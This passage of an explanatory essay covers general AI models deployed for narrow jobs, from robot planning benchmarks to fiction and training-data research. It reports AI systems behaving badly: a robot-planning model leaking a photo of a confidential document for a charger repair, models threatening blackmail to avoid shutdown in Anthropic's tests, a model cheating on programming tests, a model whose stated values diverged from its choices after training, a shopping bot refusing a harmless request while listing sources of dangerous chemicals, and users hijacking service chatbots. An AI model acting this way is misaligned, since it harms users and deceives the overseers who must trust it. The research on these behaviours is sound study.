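A maker that wants its robot to do many jobs also has good reasons to start with one. Repeating a task thousands of times reveals weak parts, and Figure redesigned its wrist electronics after the BMW trial. A narrow job also makes it easier to see whether the robot is good enough. Both deployments are evidence that humanoids can do useful repetitive work, but neither company has published how its cost per part or tote compares with a fixed arm's, which a buyer would want to know.

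Most robot buyers still choose machines that aren't humanoid. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, and many of those went to laboratories, schools and shows. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, or roughly 40 for every humanoid shipped in 2025. The ratio is probably smaller now because humanoid sales have been rising quickly.

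### Asking a language model to pass the butter

A robot also needs something to decide what its body should do. Many companies use a language model to plan and a second network to turn the plan into movements. In October 2025, *Butter-Bench*, by Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, tested how well leading language models could plan. The researchers work at Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in real businesses. They took their task from a cartoon about a robot whose only purpose is to pass the butter.

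The researchers avoided the problem of human-like hands by using a small wheeled robot that looks like a robot vacuum. The robot's own software built a map and steered around obstacles. The language model used photographs and the map to choose one action at a time, such as driving forward, turning, going to a point on the map or sending somebody a message.

The researchers divided the delivery into five smaller tasks and added a sixth that combined them. Each model tried each task five times. Three people also operated the robot through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. These are the success rates of the three best models and the people:

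| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Divide a long route into short moves | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
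| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

With only five attempts at each task, a score of 20% is a single success, and Gemini's lead over Claude is one success in 30 attempts. The gap between the models and the people is much too large to be explained by the small number of attempts.

Some failures were social. Grok 4, another of the models, told a customer that the butter had arrived, then returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Other failures were spatial. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that a particular bag held the butter, but it turned to get a better look, lost its bearings and gave up. The researchers thought its 60% score on route planning was mostly luck, because failed attempts had let the robot drift around a corner towards its goal.

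The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that it had wheels. Even then, one model moved closer to some stairs to take a photograph that would warn the researchers about them, and drove off the edge. In another test, the researchers let the battery run low and offered to fix the charger if the model sent them a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without recognizing that it showed a confidential document.

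These models could write software and answer difficult science questions, but those abilities didn't help them deliver butter. They lacked the spatial and social judgement the job needed. People succeeded with the same wheels, camera and map, so a more human body would not have fixed the main problem.

Extra training for robotics work didn't obviously fix the problem either. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, adapted for reasoning about physical spaces, averaged 27%, below the general Gemini 2.5 Pro. The adapted model may have started from a smaller version of Gemini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

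All the published scores are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space interview, Andon Labs' founders said an older Claude model wrote a musical about its docking problems when its battery ran down and the charger failed. Later models didn't react as dramatically. But the founders said no model had done better than chance on another of their tests, in which the model has to produce a floor plan of a flat from 20 photographs.

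*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the control of arms and hands, which Butter-Bench had deliberately left out. Language models directed simulated robot arms in 42 tasks. The models chose where each hand should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on average, compared with 19.3% for the best of 40 specialised robot-control systems and 0.9% for the older GPT-5.5.

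Astra did well when a task depended on understanding. It arranged tiles to form the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised system exceeded 5%. It often failed completely when a task needed precision. It never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which one specialised system did in 59% of attempts. In a task based on a tile game, it could pick out the matching tile but never completed the move, whereas the best specialised system succeeded in 90% of attempts.

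Zhang and colleagues gave the language models, but not the specialised systems, written descriptions of each task, so the overall ranking isn't a fair comparison. The pattern of failures still fits Brooks's view that dexterity is the hard part, although the researchers couldn't tell whether Astra lacked physical knowledge, good enough vision or a suitable way to control the arms.

### The Turing Trap

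If ordinary human tasks are so hard for machines, engineers might do better to build machines for work that people can't do. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that too few of them try. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine has to imitate a person in conversation. He uses "human-like AI" to mean systems that copy human abilities, whatever their shape. An industrial arm that takes over a welder's work would count, so the small number of humanoid robots on the market doesn't refute him.

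Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, distinguishes automation, in which a machine replaces a worker, from augmentation, in which it lets a worker do something new. A bulldozer driver is far more valuable than a labourer with a shovel and can ask for higher wages. If a machine replaces the driver, more of the gains go to the machine's owner. The trap is that people who lose their economic power this way may also lose the political power they would need to win back a share of those gains.

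He thinks that engineers, businesses and governments all have reasons to prefer automation. A human ability is a convenient target for engineers because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful. Businesses can swap one worker for one machine and easily measure the saving, whereas inventing a new way of working means changing much of the organisation. Humanoid makers appeal to this preference when they promise that a robot can step straight into an existing job.

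Taxes add to the pressure. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both owe tax on their profits, but only the first also generates payroll and income taxes on wages. He concludes that the tax system favours the company without workers.

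Imitating human workers can also limit what a technology achieves. Brynjolfsson imagines an inventor in ancient Greece who automated every job of the time, including pottery, herding and bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pots, but no modern medicine. Similarly, Jeff Bezos could have saved a little money by putting robot cashiers in bookshops, but Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books.

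The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in 2023 that a machine can replace one worker's skill while augmenting another worker. London taxi drivers once needed years to memorise the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that knowledge, which hurt the drivers who had it but let many other people drive for a living. Engineers who try to copy a rare human skill may therefore spread opportunities more widely, even if they never think about augmentation.

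This is a good objection to judging a technology by whether its makers imitated people. It applies less well to a machine that can do the whole job, because no worker is left to augment. Brynjolfsson thought in 2022 that such machines were a long way off for most occupations. He also granted that human-like intelligence is valuable because it copes with unusual situations. The same ability makes a general system attractive for jobs with difficult inputs.

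### Human-like manner in customer service

Copying a person's manner costs far less than copying a person's body. A company can give its chatbot a first name, a photograph and some small talk. These don't make the chatbot better at finding a lost parcel, but companies usually hope they will make customers trust it more.

On average, customers seem to respond well to human-like machines. In *Understanding Anthropomorphism in Service Provision* (2021), Blut and colleagues combined the results of 108 samples, covering 11,053 people who had dealt with service robots or chatbots, and found that people were generally more willing to use a machine when they saw it as human-like. However, willingness in a study is weaker evidence than repeat business, and the effect varied with the kind of machine and service.

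Anger can reverse the effect. In *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic and colleagues examined chats from a telecommunications company and ran several experiments. Customers who were already angry were less satisfied with a chatbot when it seemed more human, and they thought worse of the company. Customers who weren't angry didn't react this way. The researchers argue that people expect more competence from a human-like bot, so its failures annoy them more.

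Even a small imitation of human behaviour can divide customers. Some designers make a chatbot pause before it answers, as if it were typing. Gnewuch and colleagues found in 2022 that such delays made people new to chatbots more willing to use one, but experienced users less willing. As more people become used to chatbots, the pause may annoy more customers than it pleases.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) studied sales calls from a financial company to more than 6,200 customers. A voice bot that didn't disclose that it was a machine sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said so at the start of the call, sales fell by almost 80%. Customers then ended calls sooner and thought the bot knew less, though its abilities were the same.

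A company could read that result as a reason to hide the fact that people are dealing with a machine. This may be illegal as well as dishonest. Since 2019, California has prohibited companies from using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Most of the experiments also predate modern language models. People may trust these models more because the models interpret requests better, or less because people have learned to recognize their mistakes.

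A friendly tone might help the restaurant chain with routine orders, but a customer complaining about sesame in a child's meal would probably prefer a plain message and a quick transfer to a staff member.

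## What has fiction led people to expect of machine minds?

Writers have given clever machines small jobs for about a century, and most explain why. Several of their reasons resemble the ones engineers and buyers have today, although in the stories the machine often hates its work. Both the robot that passes butter and the argument for human-shaped machines appeared in fiction before anyone tried them in an office or a factory.

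### Taking abilities out and putting them in

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. Rossum’s Universal Robots* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is set in a factory that makes artificial workers from living matter. A university study page, *RUR*, describes how one of the factory's two founders, old Rossum, wanted to copy a human being in painstaking detail, while the other, young Rossum, sold a stripped-down version as cheap labour. The factory's manager, Domin, asks a visitor, Helena, what kind of worker is best. She suggests an honest and hardworking one, but he tells her it is the cheapest: "The one whose requirements are the smallest."

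In Čapek's play, young Rossum removed whatever made a person expensive without speeding up the work, and Domin's examples include playing the piano and going for walks. But he kept the intelligence, and Domin boasts that the robots have an enormous amount of it and lack only a soul. Even a robot that stacks crates therefore has plenty of capability it doesn't need, although its designer set out to remove everything unnecessary.

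The factory later puts some of the missing parts back. Robots damage themselves because nothing hurts them, so the chief physiologist, Dr Gall, works on giving them a sense of pain. At Helena's request, he also secretly changes a few hundred robots to make them more like people. The robots eventually revolt. According to the introduction to Project Gutenberg's edition of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, they kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he is a worker. With the company's physicist dead, nobody left alive knows how to make more robots.

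Young Rossum reasons much as Drexler did when he expected optimisation to remove whatever a task doesn't use. His success is less realistic, because the pruning and unlearning experiments give little reason to think an engineer could keep all of a neural network's intelligence while removing everything else. Gall's work on pain is closer to ordinary engineering, because the job turned out to need something the designer had considered unnecessary.

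In Stanisław Lem's "The Washing Machine Tragedy", a comic story from the early 1960s, manufacturers give washing machines abilities that have nothing to do with washing clothes. Two companies, Nuddlegg and Snodgrass, try to outdo each other with every new model, so they build machines that can embroider, write verse and hold conversations. Some later models look like film stars, and some machines turn to crime.

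Real companies also add features because a competitor has them, and customers who can't easily judge how well a machine washes may compare lists of features instead. Adding features has become easier, since a manufacturer that wanted a talking washing machine could rent a general model instead of designing a new kind of brain. But it would pay a little every time the owner chatted with the machine, so it would have a reason to stop adding features, and Lem's companies don't seem to have one.

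Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a BBC radio series in 1978, makes fun of a similar sales policy. The Sirius Cybernetics Corporation advertises machines with "Genuine People Personalities", including doors that are delighted to open. One of its prototypes is Marvin, a depressed robot who complains that he has a brain the size of a planet and has to escort visitors to the ship's bridge. The company adds personalities to sell its machines, and the joke is that they make the machines worse. Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers were less satisfied with human-like chatbots, which suggests that this can happen to real products too. Adams gives no similar reason for making Marvin so intelligent.

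The butter robot in a 2014 episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* has even less of a business case. Rick, a brilliant inventor, builds it at the breakfast table. It asks what its purpose is and despairs when told that it passes butter. Rick can make an intelligent machine in minutes from spare parts, so he has no reason to look for a simpler design. A small restaurant that rents a general model also has little reason to look for a weaker one, but its model already exists. Rick builds a new mind for a single job, which nobody without his abilities could afford to do.

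### Sharing one mind, or copying it

In Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel* (1954), a detective asks a robot designer why anyone makes robots in human form. The designer imagines a farmer who needs a tractor, a reaper, a milking machine and a car. The farmer could buy machines that each have their own artificial brain, or buy ordinary machines and one robot to operate them all. The designer claims the second choice costs only a fiftieth or a hundredth as much. The robot needs a human shape because the machines are built for human hands and feet.

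The saving comes from buying one expensive brain instead of many. If a brain costs B, an ordinary machine costs m, the robot's body costs R and the farm needs k machines, the two totals are

brains in every machine: k × (B + m)
one robot: B + R + k × m.

If a farm has k machines, giving each its own mind costs at most k times as much as using one robot to drive them all. The designer's fifty-to-one saving would therefore require more than fifty machines. A farm with ten would save at most nine-tenths of the cost, and the robot could drive only one machine at a time. The designer exaggerates, but sharing the cost of one mind across many uses is also what makes general models cheap.

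Asimov treated a brain as hardware that someone had to manufacture for every robot. A trained model is a file, and its owner can copy it for almost nothing. The tractor and the reaper could both use the same model without a robot in the driver's seat, provided that each had a suitable computer or a connection to one. The economic argument for sharing a mind still holds up, but the argument for giving that mind a human body now depends on how hard it is to replace or convert the old machines.

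In "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a woman pays a company to copy her mind so that the copy can run her house. Its tasks include making her toast exactly as she likes it. The copy believes that it is the woman and refuses to work. It gives in after a technician changes its sense of time so that it experiences months with nothing to do.

The company in this story uses a whole human mind partly because the mind already knows what the customer wants. Nobody has to ask the customer how brown she likes her toast or write rules for days when she feels ill. General models offer a weaker version of this advantage, since they can follow a loosely worded request that no programmer anticipated. But they don't start out knowing a particular customer's tastes, and a company could record how she likes her toast without copying her mind.

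"Lena" (2021), by the British writer qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article from the future. It follows the first scan of a human brain from its rise in popularity in 2031 to its overuse and obsolescence, according to *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023). Companies run copies of the scanned man, Miguel Acevedo, on ordinary computers. The essay *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023) calls this the start of the "workloading" industry, in which virtual people do jobs. Mercator thinks the story is mainly about dehumanisation and automation, but also sees a resemblance between the scan and a language model.

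Copies of Acevedo drive vehicles and operate machines in warehouses and kitchens. Their work is good at first but gets worse after a few hundred hours of experienced time, and they later rebel. Scans made specifically for such jobs last much longer. Operators can delete a tired copy and start again from the original file.

Of all these stories, "Lena" comes closest to how firms use language models. An original that was hard to produce can be easy to copy, it serves many jobs, and each new session can begin from the same state. qntm also allowed that specialists could do some jobs better. Unlike the mind in the story, language models come from training on text by huge numbers of people, not from a brain scan. Running a large model also costs money every time, so easy copying alone doesn't make it the sensible choice for a simple job.

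The copies of Acevedo and the copy in "White Christmas" suffer because they are copies of people. Marvin and the butter robot suffer because their writers gave them human reactions to a dull job. None of the reasons for using a general model implies that it will be bored, or that boredom will lead to revolt. People who know such machines mainly from fiction could easily expect both.

### Can a story count as evidence?

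Yudkowsky warned against this kind of inference in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He writes that when he introduces the subject of advanced AI, the first reply is about the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003 and defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for writing fiction.

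A forecaster can say that one outcome has a 60% chance and another 40%, but a novelist has to choose one, and will often choose the more dramatic. Each detail the novelist adds also makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a plot depends on five independent events, each with an even chance of happening, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. Readers may still find a detailed story more likely than a vague one because it is easier to imagine. Yudkowsky also worries that people who know a film is invented will still base their expectations on it and adjust them too little.

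The number of stories about overqualified robots is hardly any evidence of how many companies will build them, because a factory that carefully matched each machine to its work would make a dull play. For the same reason, sounding like a film doesn't make a possibility less likely. Firms may have practical reasons to put a very capable model in a restaurant's order system, however absurd Marvin, the overqualified robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, may seem.

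Yudkowsky's essay also gives the usual defence of such examples, which is that nobody claims the films are true, but science fiction contains an author's attempt to picture the future, and it seems wasteful to ignore that work. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* is similarly favourable and uses the killer robots of *Terminator* as its example.

This is a reasonable defence of using fiction as a source of ideas. Asimov's designer makes a claim about costs that readers can check against figures from outside the novel, and the claim is partly right. Lem suggests a mechanism, competition over features, that researchers could look for in real markets. A story can show how a reason might work, but evidence of how often it works must come from elsewhere. Yudkowsky took his flooded workshop from *Fantasia*, but his argument would be just as strong without the cartoon.

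### What people take from stories

Even if stories are poor evidence, they may still influence what people believe. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, came from workshops held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It concluded that popular stories in the English-speaking West tend to be either far too hopeful or melodramatically gloomy, and that they concentrate on machines with human bodies. It warned that such stories could give the public false expectations and distract from more immediate problems. These were the judgements of experts who had discussed the stories, and the workshops weren't designed to measure how stories change people's opinions.

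The following year, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published *"Scary Robots"*, a survey of just over 1,000 people in the UK. Asked what AI was, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition and 25% said it meant robots. The survey also asked how they felt about eight common ideas about the future of AI, four hopeful and four frightening. Only two caused more excitement than concern: that AI would make life easier and that it would help people live longer. Respondents were most familiar with ideas about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people.

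The survey shows that many people share the fears found in films, and that a quarter of them picture AI with a body, but it doesn't show that the films are responsible. It measured reactions to ideas that appear in fiction without changing how much fiction anyone had seen. People can also learn to worry about automation from the news or from losing a job.

Fiction could also matter through its influence on researchers, because they decide what to build. In *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a part in six areas: what people chose to research, their choice of career, how they formed communities, how they explained their work, how they thought about ethics, and how they imagined technology and society developing together. The study was a pilot, and it relied on what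 the researchers remembered and thought important. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether they would have done different work if they had read other books.

Historical records can sometimes show part of fiction's influence on one person. In *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI*, Wiscomb (2021) assembled an archive from the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, and argues that literature had an important influence on his life and work. The dissertation deliberately looks beyond the usual question of how science fiction portrays machines. A scientist might take an idea about human decisions from an ordinary novel, an influence that would be hard to find by counting robots in films.

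Political scientists have tested fiction's influence on the public more directly. On Good Authority, a political science website, Young and Carpenter described an experiment on whether science fiction affects support for a ban on autonomous weapons. They asked because activists call these weapons "killer robots" and the media often use images from films. Their survey found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. This correlation doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, because people who already distrusted such machines may have been more likely to watch them.

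In the experimental part of the study, researchers reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking for their opinions. The reminder strengthened the connection between viewing and opposition mainly among people who had watched a lot of these films. Since the researchers controlled who got the reminder, this is better evidence of an effect than the viewing figures. But the experiment measured the effect of bringing films to mind just before a question, not the effect of watching them for years.

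Carpenter also tested whether the label "killer robots" affected support. Some respondents read about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and others about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. Support was much the same in both groups. She concluded that campaigners were expressing a fear the public already had, though the phrase did seem to affect media coverage. The result doesn't rule out an influence from fiction. If people had already learned from films to fear armed machines, a drier description might frighten them just as much.

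Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their main events for a later paper, *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*. That approach can reveal how people use references to fiction when they argue about policy, which a survey can't do. It is less useful for estimating how a treaty debate would have gone without those references.

An experiment within a nationally representative online survey has since tested pictures as well as words. It combined four kinds of text about AI, including one with no particular slant, with four kinds of image, including one that showed menacing AIs from films. Text could change people's support for AI, and so could images shown with text, but images alone did not. Other surveys have found that how much science fiction people watch predicts their attitudes to AI and robots, but these too leave open whether the viewing came first. A single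 frightening picture therefore seems to do little by itself. The effect of a lifetime of such pictures remains unknown, and measuring it would require controlling what people watched for years.

### Stories in the training data

Fiction can now reach machines without going through people, because developers train language models on enormous collections of text that include novels and discussions of films. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, point out that many engineers believe fiction is rich enough to cover every kind of social situation, although few have examined the belief. They studied BERT, an influential language model that Google released in 2018 after training it on Wikipedia and a large collection of self-published books, many of them novels. They found that BERT uses familiar features of fiction.

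Training text may also shape how a model behaves when it plays an assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of traits, values and stylistic habits that stay the same across one speaker's writing. A model that can work out which persona it is reading can better predict the next words. Several researchers have therefore suggested that models learn to imitate many personas during pretraining, their first and longest stage of training, and that developers later build the assistant from fragments of those personas. If some fragments come from stories about treacherous computers, the assistant might act treacherously in some circumstances.

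Anthropic came to suspect something like this after a set of tests it published in 2025. In the best known, a model working inside a fictional company learned that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Models from several developers sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's training after pretraining had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They decided that the problem was mostly a gap in that training, which consisted largely of conversations and included few cases in which a model acted through tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

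On this account, Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in that story would do. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. The Next Web (2026) quotes a broader version of Anthropic's explanation, in which the cause is "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text would include news articles, forum arguments and papers by AI safety researchers, as well as fiction.

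To test the idea, Anthropic's researchers trained models on stories they had generated about AIs that behaved well. About 14 million tokens of stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, although none was written with blackmail in mind. In a larger experiment, they combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

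Many of these stories were about ordinary but difficult conversations, and the narration described how the AI character made decisions, set boundaries and kept calm. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these details mattered, or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would have worked. The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version, lists the stories among the methods that improved behaviour in situations very different from those in training.

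The experiments show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that bad stories caused the problem. Similarly, a course on manners might make a company's staff less rude, whatever had made them rude. To test whether bad stories were the cause, researchers would have to change the text a model is first trained on.

### Training models on different accounts of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They left the text about AI as it was for one model and removed most of it for another. For two more, they added documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other. All the models then answered thousands of questions by choosing between what a safe AI would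 do and an action that would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or deceive people.

The researchers wrote the extra documents to match some of the questions but not others. These are the rates at which the models chose the bad action before any training as assistants:

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
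| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, which is better evidence than Anthropic's that existing writing about AI affects models. But the researchers removed much more than science fiction. Their filter covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the effect came from novels rather than news or technical papers.

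The extra documents about bad AIs had a smaller effect than those about good ones, and the effect didn't extend to the other questions. The timing of the documents also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added fewer documents about bad AIs at the very end of pretraining, the model chose the bad action on 74% of the matching questions and 68% of the others.

All four models in the table then received the same training as assistants, and some of the differences remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unaltered text. Surprisingly, the model given extra text about bad AIs throughout its training now did better than the one trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to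 remove. If so, removing every story about an evil computer from the training text wouldn't necessarily make a model safer.

Fiction did poorly when the researchers tested it separately. In one trial, they rewrote public domain novels to include a good AI, such as a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. The collection had 5,219 texts and about 881 million tokens. Direct descriptions of AIs making the right choice in dangerous situations improved the models' answers far more. Much of a novel describes scenery, plot and other characters, so it contains less information about the AI per token. The direct descriptions also resembled the test questions more closely, which may have given them an unfair advantage.

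These models were small, and choosing between two written answers is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers trained one model for each condition, so they couldn't measure how much results vary by chance between training runs. Anthropic's larger models might explain why its results for fiction differed from those of Tice and colleagues, as might differences in the stories or tests. Anthropic wrote stories around the character it wanted its assistant to have, while the loyal companion on Huckleberry Finn's raft had little in common with an office assistant facing shutdown.

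### Learning from human characters

*Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories can influence an assistant even if they contain no AI. The researchers fine-tuned finished models on short stories about one person helping another. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such stories. In 100 of them, the helper gave good advice until the other person became insulting, and then gave advice that sounded friendly but was subtly harmful.

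The researchers tested the model in ordinary conversations on other subjects, including medical questions and home safety. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when users insulted it and in none when they stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users, so the training format alone didn't cause the change.

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* tested something close to Marvin's complaint. The researchers wrote stories in which a helper gave correct, polite advice about spreadsheets while its body language suggested that it disliked the work. They removed stories that stated the dislike openly. After training on the remaining stories, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, chose a spreadsheet task over one that involved comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in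 which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

A model can therefore pick up a preference about work from a character that never mentions that preference. This doesn't show that the model is bored or feels anything, and the test measured what the model chose, not how well it would do a task it had rejected. But a model might imitate a bored servant because such servants are common in its training text, whether or not spare intelligence causes boredom.

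Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. The researchers trained it on a mix of stories about helpful people and stories about dismissive ones, and gave each group a different habit. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. After training, the assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10% of the time. When the researchers instructed it to be dismissive, it favoured the dismissive characters' habit instead, so it had learned both.

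By this reasoning, a courteous assistant may learn less from Marvin, who complains constantly, than from a polite helper who quietly dislikes the job. Nobody has tested that with real novels. The experimental stories were only 500 to 1,000 words long, had little plot and repeated the same trait hundreds or thousands of times. They also came after the rest of the model's training, when a small amount of text can have a large effect. One novel among trillions of tokens would probably have much less influence.

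### How easily later training overrides the effect

Other experiments suggest that a model can learn a description of good behaviour without relying on it very firmly. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns trading ships to routes. The model could choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter of seven rules. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed the charter, then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

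When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the job examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still state the rules and endorsed them about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values wouldn't have noticed the change.

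Baines and colleagues also left two of the seven rules out of the job examples. One model followed those two rules 19% of the time without the charter documents and 53% with them. A second model improved only from 26% to 37%. The documents helped, but neither model reliably followed the rules that the later examples had omitted.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examines a related problem, in which training a model to cheat on programming tests can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers tried to prevent this with about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, hoping that a model which cheated would not come to see itself as bad in general. They then trained it on programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent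 this kind of spread with their documents about well-behaved AIs.

The documents about shipping and cheating were not fiction in the ordinary sense, so these results apply to novels only indirectly, but they fit Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests. In the shipping experiment, the documents mattered most when the later examples left the choice open, and a few clear examples were enough to outweigh them. If stories work the same way, they will have little effect on how a restaurant bot takes orders once the chain has fine-tuned it on thousands of real orders. They could have more effect when a customer or a software fault puts the bot in a situation that those orders didn't cover.

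## What happens when a deployed system can do far more than its job?

In March 2026, people began sharing screenshots that appeared to show Pepper, the ordering assistant for the burrito chain Chipotle, writing computer programs. Pepper had been taking orders since June 2020. According to Marketing Dive, it originally worked through Facebook Messenger, where it found the customer's nearest restaurant, took an order in menu choices or ordinary words, and handled the payment. Chipotle (2022) called it a concierge chatbot. Pepper's job has never required knowledge of programming.

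### What Pepper did, and what is in doubt

Wright (2026) reports in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* that developers found Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, would answer complex coding questions and write Python code. One developer then worked out how to use Pepper from other software. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected it to an open-source coding tool, added Chipotle's colours and named the result ChipotlAI Max. By early June, Chipotle had changed the service so that the connection no longer worked.

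Chipotle disputes the story. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* quotes a Chipotle spokeswoman who called the viral post "Photoshopped" and said that Pepper didn't use generative AI and couldn't code. Some forum users thought that screenshots of this kind looked fake. A nearly identical claim about McDonald's spread later, and many posts repeating it used the same image. A source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence for that claim.

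The man who posted about Pepper on LinkedIn also had a commercial interest in the subject. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) lists Docket, which he runs, among the companies that sell tools for testing such bots.

Still, the denial is hard to reconcile with later events. CX Foundation reported on 24 March that Chipotle had already stopped customers from having irrelevant conversations with the bot, and Wright describes a further change after Dezendorf's project. Chipotle would have needed neither change if the bot couldn't write code. Dezendorf also published his software, which is harder to fake than a screenshot because other developers could try it. Pepper probably did write code, although neither article describes an independent test.

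Nobody has confirmed which model wrote it. Wright says Pepper ran on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. The project's own page, quoted in Downes's *ChipotlAI-Max* (2026), also names Amelia and adds "not Claude, not GPT", but this is only the developers' claim. A program that follows a fixed conversation script can't write new software, so if the reports are true, a language model must have been producing the answers, perhaps one that Amelia passed requests to.

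Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, is a clearer case. Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got it to do work unrelated to shopping, and that people on Reddit identified the model behind it as Anthropic's Claude. Although Rufus had far more ability than its job required, in one test it refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing but then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals.

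Similar episodes go back at least to December 2023, when Chris Bakke got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. The dealership didn't honour the deal. Another visitor had the same chatbot write Python code for fluid-flow equations.

The main consequence for Chipotle was jokes. CX Foundation thought the company had also risked a large bill for tokens, while a law professor told Wright that the activity didn't meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs. Both could be right, because the cost depends on how many people join in and what they ask for. Suppose an order uses 2,000 tokens and costs one cent, as in the earlier example of a restaurant chain. A coding tool that sends whole files back and forth might use two million tokens in an afternoon, which would cost $10, the same as 1,000 orders. Two people running such a tool through the bot would hardly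 matter to a chain that already spends $500 a day on it, but fifty would double the day's bill.

### Capability, permission and tendency

A burrito bot that can write code is funny partly because it can't do much with that code. To judge whether surplus capability is dangerous, we have to consider separately what a system can do, what it has permission to access, and what it tends to do.

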